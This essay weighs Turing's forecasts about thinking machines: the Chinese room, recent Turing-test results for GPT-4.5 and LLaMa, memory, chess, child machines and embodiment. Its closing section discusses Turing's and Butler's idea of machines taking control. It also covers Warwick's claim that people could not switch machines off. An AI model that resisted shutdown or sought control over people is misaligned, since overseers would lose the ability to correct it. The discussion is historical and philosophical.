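In Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, the people outside see only the answers and wrongly think they are dealing with a Chinese speaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, it follows from Searle's argument that the Turing test is inadequate. A higher score would not change this, because Searle already assumes the machine gets a perfect one.

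Most of the dispute is about the third step. A common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and the understanding might belong to the whole, including the program and his notes. Searle answered that he could memorise all of it and still not understand Chinese. His critics say this assumes what he needs to prove, since a second system running in his head might understand what he does not.

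Searle's example was a 1970s program that answered questions about stories, but his argument also applies to language models, which run by fixed steps that a person could in principle do by hand. Language models take far more steps, however. LLaMa-3.1-405B, the other model that did well in Jones and Bergen's trial, needs roughly 800 billion additions and multiplications for each word or piece of a word, which would take a person about 25,000 years at one a second. This does not refute the argument, which is about what is possible in principle, but it makes the second step less secure, because nobody has a reliable intuition about what would or would not understand Chinese in such a process.

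David Harel's commentary, *A Turing-Like Test for Modelling Nature* (2013), avoids the question of understanding and proposes applying the idea of the test to models of natural systems. *The Human or Machine Issue* cites Harel for using such tests to measure how faithfully a model reproduces its original. A biologist could ask whether experts can tell a simulated organism's behaviour from a real one's, and nobody would conclude from a good result that the simulation was alive. By this standard, GPT-4.5 is a good but imperfect model of how a student chats online. Its score of 73 per cent counts as an error in the model, since a perfect copy would score 50.

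### Friendly and hostile judges

The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that it makes no sense to ask whether language models have passed "the" Turing test, because there are only various tests like it. He draws on Dennett's later work to distinguish "friendly conversation" from "aggressive probing". In a friendly conversation, an ordinary person chats with the machine and either cannot tell it from a human or is not interested in trying. In aggressive probing, an expert looks for abilities the machine lacks, so a model that succeeds with the ordinary person can still fail with the expert.

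Rapaport thinks Turing would have said that language models pass such tests, but not that they think. He cares more about whether people take a model to be intelligent than about whether it is. Anyone who accepts the AI summary above their Google results without checking it has in effect judged it as good as an answer from a knowledgeable person. Rapaport thinks the social and moral problems of taking a model's output at face value are the same whether or not it has passed a Turing test.

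The distinction between judges also helps in assessing Dennett's 1985 argument. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were trying to identify the machine, but few probed very hard. Their errors count towards Turing's forecast because he specified average interrogators. A sceptic of the kind Dennett had in mind would want the model tested by people who knew where language models go wrong and had unlimited time to question it.

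## Turing's predictions about computer memory, language, chess, learning and control

Turing made other predictions between 1948 and 1953 that are easier to check than whether a machine thinks, on which people may never agree. His predictions about computer memory and how people would talk were for the end of the twentieth century, as was the 30 per cent forecast. He gave no date for a strong chess program or a machine that learns, and he allowed a thousand years for machines that might outdo us altogether.

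### Memory and labour

In 1950, Turing thought a machine would need to store about 10⁹ binary digits (bits), or 125 megabytes, to play the imitation game well. That was half his figure for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and about 5,700 times the capacity of the Manchester computer, which he put at 174,380 bits. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Turing favoured the low end and thought most of the brain's storage probably held visual impressions. He said he would be surprised if the game took more than 10⁹ bits, "at any rate against a blind man".

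Turing predicted both that computers would have this much storage by about 2000 and that it would be enough. Bishop considered only the first prediction. In his 2009 editorial, he said Turing had predicted computers with "1G of storage", and called this "relatively accurate". If he meant a gigabyte, his figure was eight times too large, because Turing was counting bits.

Judged by the correct figure, the accuracy of Turing's prediction depends on the kind of storage. Mansfield (1986), the editor of a computer magazine, converted Turing's number to 119 megabytes, using the binary megabyte of 1,048,576 bytes, and said that the disks of the magazine's own editing system already held more. Turing was therefore at least 14 years too cautious about disks. His figure was almost exactly right for main memory, since a new home computer in 2000 typically had 64 or 128 megabytes. Mansfield added that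 the magazine's system would never pass the Turing test, which fits Turing's view that the problem was "mainly one of programming".

It is harder to say whether 10⁹ bits is enough. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which interrogators picked as the human in 56 per cent of games, consists of 405 billion numbers, which take up about 6.5 trillion bits at the usual 16 bits each. That is about 6,500 times what Turing allowed, but a much smaller machine might also succeed. Eugene Goostman worked from keywords and was presumably tiny by comparison, so anyone who accepts its 33 per cent as a pass should probably also accept that 10⁹ bits was ample.

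Turing was much further off about speed. He thought computers probably did not need to be any faster, because their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. LLaMa performs about 800 billion operations for each word or piece of a word, which would take 25 years at a thousand operations a second, roughly the speed of the Manchester computer.

Turing also estimated the labour. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job:

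60 people × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

Turing's figure of sixty people assumes that they work every day of the year and, as he added, that "nothing went into the wastepaper basket". With 250 working days a year, the job would take eighty people. He was hardly forecasting a staff of sixty, since he wrote in the next sentence that "some more expeditious method seems desirable". Filling LLaMa's 6.5 trillion bits by hand would take the same sixty people about 300,000 years. Its developers had a computer set the numbers by training the model on text, which is much closer to the method Turing went on to recommend.

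### Speaking of machines thinking

Turing predicted that by the end of the twentieth century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He had rejected a Gallup poll as a way to settle whether machines can think, but a poll would be a good way to test this prediction, because it concerns what people say and what others accept without objecting. Pollsters would have to ask whether people object when somebody says that a machine thinks. Asking whether AI is conscious or intelligent would measure something else.

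When Turing wrote, people were certain to contradict him. Jefferson had said in 1949 that when we hear "that wireless valves think, we may despair of language". In the 1951 broadcast, which *The Essential Turing* (2004) reprints, Turing said that most scientists probably regarded the phrase "mechanical brain" as a newspaper stunt. One mathematician he knew took the opposite view, and had told him that although people denied the machines were brains, the two of them knew better.

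Bishop thought it "very doubtful" that meeting the 30 per cent forecast would change educated opinion, because philosophers had criticised the test extensively since 1950. Turing forecast both the success rate and the change in opinion, but he joined the two forecasts with "nevertheless" and never said that the first would cause the second. Bishop was right, though, that success in the game would not end the argument. GPT-4.5 did far better than Turing had forecast, and philosophers still dispute what its score means.

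Everyday language has moved a long way towards Turing's forecast, a couple of decades late. AI companies label the working a model writes out before its answer as "thinking", and users repeat the word without objection. This is limited evidence for the forecast, since people have long said that a chess computer was thinking about its move without meaning much by it. Turing also predicted a change in opinion, which has not yet clearly happened. Followers of Searle, among others, still dispute the serious claim that a language model thinks.

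### Chess

Turing's paper on chess appeared in 1953, and the mathematician Alan Slomson and the chess master David Levy wrote commentaries on it for the volume. Turing distinguished several meanings of "a machine to play chess". He wrote that building a machine that only obeyed the rules, or one that solved problems such as finding a forced mate in three moves, "certainly can be done". The German-born engineer Dietrich Prinz had run a program for mate-in-two problems at Manchester in November 1951. Turing also said that a machine could play a reasonably good game, and he answered "I believe so" to the question of whether it could improve from game to game by learning from experience.

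Turing supported his yes with a method. The program examines each move it could make and each reply, and follows some lines further, mainly captures and recaptures, until the position is quiet. It then adds up each side's pieces, counting 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight, 3½ for a bishop, 5 for a rook and 10 for a queen. It works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side will choose what is best for itself, to find the move with the best guaranteed result. Turing divided the program's total by its opponent's instead of subtracting, to make the program more likely to exchange pieces when it was ahead. If it leads by 20 points to 17 and the players trade rooks, the difference is still 3, but the ratio rises from 1.18 to 1.25.

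No computer ran Turing's program in his lifetime. In 1948 he and the economist David Champernowne worked through an earlier version, Turochamp, with pencil and paper, and it beat Champernowne's wife, who was a beginner. Champernowne recalled that they concluded a computer would have a fair chance of beating a beginner, or at least of reaching a winning position. The former world champion Garry Kasparov played Turochamp on stage in June 2012 and won in 16 moves, according to the University of Manchester's *Kasparov versus Turing* (2012). But he told ChessBase that he would have expected it to give an amateur "some serious problems", though it looked only two moves ahead.

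Turing also rejected the idea that a program could never play better than the person who wrote it. He compared this to saying that no animal can swallow an animal heavier than itself, and said that as far as he knew both claims were untrue. A fast machine might look further ahead than its author could. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, did this, examining 200 million possible moves a second. None of its programmers could have seriously challenged Kasparov themselves.

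At a party in 1968, Levy disagreed with the AI pioneer John McCarthy about how soon a program would beat Levy at chess. In *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), he recalls offering McCarthy a ten-year bet of £500, half of which their host, Donald Michie, took on. Levy won the bet in 1978, but lost to Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, in 1989. Turing was wise to leave out a date, since many early optimists correctly predicted that computers would win at chess but expected it decades too soon.

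Copeland was less impressed by Deep Blue in his 2004 edition of Turing's papers. He wrote that it had bulldozed its way to victory, and that chess programs had improved much more because of faster hardware than because of advances in AI. Turing had hoped that chess programming would show something about how people think, but Copeland judged that we had learned little or nothing about this from it.

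This was a fair verdict on Deep Blue, but the part about hardware is now out of date. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, learned by playing against itself, and then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. It still needed thousands of specialised processors to train. AlphaZero also confirms Turing's belief that a machine could improve through experience. He had suggested a similar but cruder method, in which the program would vary the values it gave to the pieces and keep whatever changes improved its results.

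Turing's 1948 chess experiment used poor players and a "paper machine". Brooks, in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, points out that chess machines have improved so much that the human opponent would now have to be a world champion to have any chance of matching one. To pass for a person at chess, a machine would have to play badly on purpose, much as Turing's imaginary machine got its addition wrong.

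### Learning

Instead of using sixty programmers, Turing preferred the quicker method of building a simple machine and teaching it. In 1950 he proposed writing a program to simulate a child's mind, which he hoped would be easier than simulating an adult's, and then educating it. He supposed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". An experimenter would build a child machine, see how well it learned, alter the design and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who could see the cause of a weakness would not have to wait for a lucky mutation.

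Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments. Turing defined these without reference to feelings. A punishment makes the machine less likely to repeat what it has just done, and a reward makes it more likely. He also saw that they could not be enough, because a pupil taught only this way receives at most one bit of information from each reward or punishment. Filling 10⁹ bits of storage would take at least 10⁹ of them, or 32 years at one a second, day and night. So the machine would also need what Turing called "unemotional" channels, such as a language for giving it orders.

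Turing had been considering the internal structure of such a machine since 1948, when he described "unorganised machines", networks of simple units connected largely at random. Training, which he described as "appropriate interference, mimicking education", would organise the network. Copeland and Proudfoot say in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism* that he was probably the first person to consider building computers from such networks of neuron-like elements. Christof Teuscher, whose commentary on Turing's networks is in the volume, makes the same claim in an earlier paper with Sanchez, *A Revival of Turing's Forgotten Connectionist Ideas*. Teuscher and Sanchez used genetic algorithms, which breed better designs by mutation and selection, to build one of these networks and train it to classify patterns.

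Turing wrote that one type of network, the B-type, would "do any required job" given enough units and enough time. Copeland and Proudfoot objected that B-type machines as he defined them cannot compute every Boolean function, that is, every rule that turns a set of yes-or-no inputs into a yes or no. Compucology's *Copeland and Proudfoot miss the mark* quotes this objection and argues that they misread Turing's design. The dispute matters less to the prediction than it might seem, because even if Turing was right that some initial setting of the network would do the job, training might never find that setting.

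Turing's 1948 report had almost no influence on the people who later built neural networks. According to the abstract of Teuscher (2002), a book on Turing's networks, the report was dismissed as a "schoolboy essay" and remained unpublished until 1968. Brooks gives the date as 1970 and says that many early computer scientists did not know of the report.

The child machine, however, is probably the best forecast in Turing's papers on AI of how people would build a machine that could play the game. A language model starts as a network of random numbers, with little built in. Its developers train it on text and then usually adjust it with rewards. Turing also predicted that the teacher would "often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", which describes today's developers well.

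His main mistake was to assume, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. Meta trained LLaMa 3.1 on more than 15 trillion words and pieces of words, whereas a child hears perhaps a hundred million words by early adolescence. Most of this training is also unlike the lessons Turing imagined in a talk of about 1951, in which a schoolmaster typed remarks to the machine, played chess and Go with it, and had two keys for pleasure and pain. A language model learns mostly by predicting the next word in documents that people wrote for other purposes.

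### Whether a learning machine needs a body

The volume includes a commentary by the roboticist Rodney Brooks called "The Case for Embodied Intelligence". Brooks wrote an essay with the same title in May 2011 for the Turing centenary conference in Manchester. He later published the essay in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, which he had posted by January 2026, when Wladawsky-Berger (2026) discussed it.

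Brooks starts from a passage in the 1948 report. Turing imagined replacing every part of a man with machinery, including television cameras, microphones, wheels and "handling servo-mechanisms". A computer would control the body from a distance. He thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but rejected it as too slow and impractical. He proposed instead to see what could be done with a brain more or less without a body in five fields: games, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. Brooks observes that games, translation and mathematics made up much of AI research in its first decade. In his view, researchers have since returned to the route that Turing thought more likely to succeed.

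Brooks also draws on Turing's idea, from the same report, that people learn largely from those around them, which Turing called "cultural search". Brooks sees this as a reason to build social robots, which can learn by interacting with people. He says that his own work of 25 years is based on both ideas.

But Turing did not think a body was essential. In his 1950 paper he wrote that "we need not be too concerned about the legs, eyes, etc.", and gave the example of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, to show that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. At the end of the paper he suggested starting either with an abstract activity such as chess, or by giving the machine the best sense organs money could buy and teaching it English. He thought people should try both.

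Programs without bodies are now strong in all five of Turing's fields. This is strong evidence against the view that a machine needs a body to do intellectual work, though Brooks's essay does not quite make that claim. He can fairly reply that language models learn from what people with bodies have written, so their success does not show that intelligence could arise without any bodies. Brooks's second idea has held up better, since training on a vast amount of human writing is a kind of cultural search, although it did not require a robot.

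### Machines taking control

At the end of *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk he wrote for a discussion group in Manchester, Turing asked his audience to assume, for the sake of argument, that intelligent machines were possible. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", he said, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

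The "therefore" needs a further argument, because a machine can be cleverer than people without having any power over them. One possible argument appears in Butler's 1872 novel, where a writer argues that people are becoming so dependent on their machines that they will end up serving them. The people of Erewhon destroy most of their machinery to prevent this.

Turing was more cautious in the broadcast of May 1951. He said that a machine that could think might be cleverer than people, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept control, perhaps by cutting the power at the right moments, he thought it would be a great humiliation for the species. He compared the danger to that of being superseded by the pig or the rat, which nobody expects for millions of years, but he thought the danger from machines was much nearer. If it came at all, he said, it would almost certainly come within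 a thousand years.

It is uncertain how seriously Turing meant this. The title of *Irony with a Point*, a paper that quotes the Manchester passage at length, suggests a sensible reading, that he was teasing his audience but had a reason for it. In the same passage, he makes fun of intellectuals who fear for their jobs and assures them that they will have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines are saying.

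No contributor to the volume is known to have assessed this prediction. Copeland's introduction to the radio scripts there is titled "Turing and the Physics of the Mind". In his 2004 introduction to the 1951 broadcast, Copeland discusses free will and whether a computer could imitate a brain, but does not assess the warning. Kevin Warwick addressed Turing's subject much more directly in an article for Times Higher Education, arguing that people will not be able to switch the machines off, because an army that did so would be defenceless and because we already depend too much on the internet. He expected machines to reach human intelligence in the "not too distant future", and told readers to be ready for "a life of slavery".

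Warwick's argument about dependence is essentially Butler's, and it answers Turing's remark about turning off the power better than anything in Turing's own talks. It explains why switching the machines off would be harmful, but does not show that people could not do it. As of December 2026, machines do not rule anybody as Butler imagined, though people have handed them a good deal of work. Turing's thousand years run until 2951, and even that date could pass without proving him wrong, since he said only "if it comes at all".
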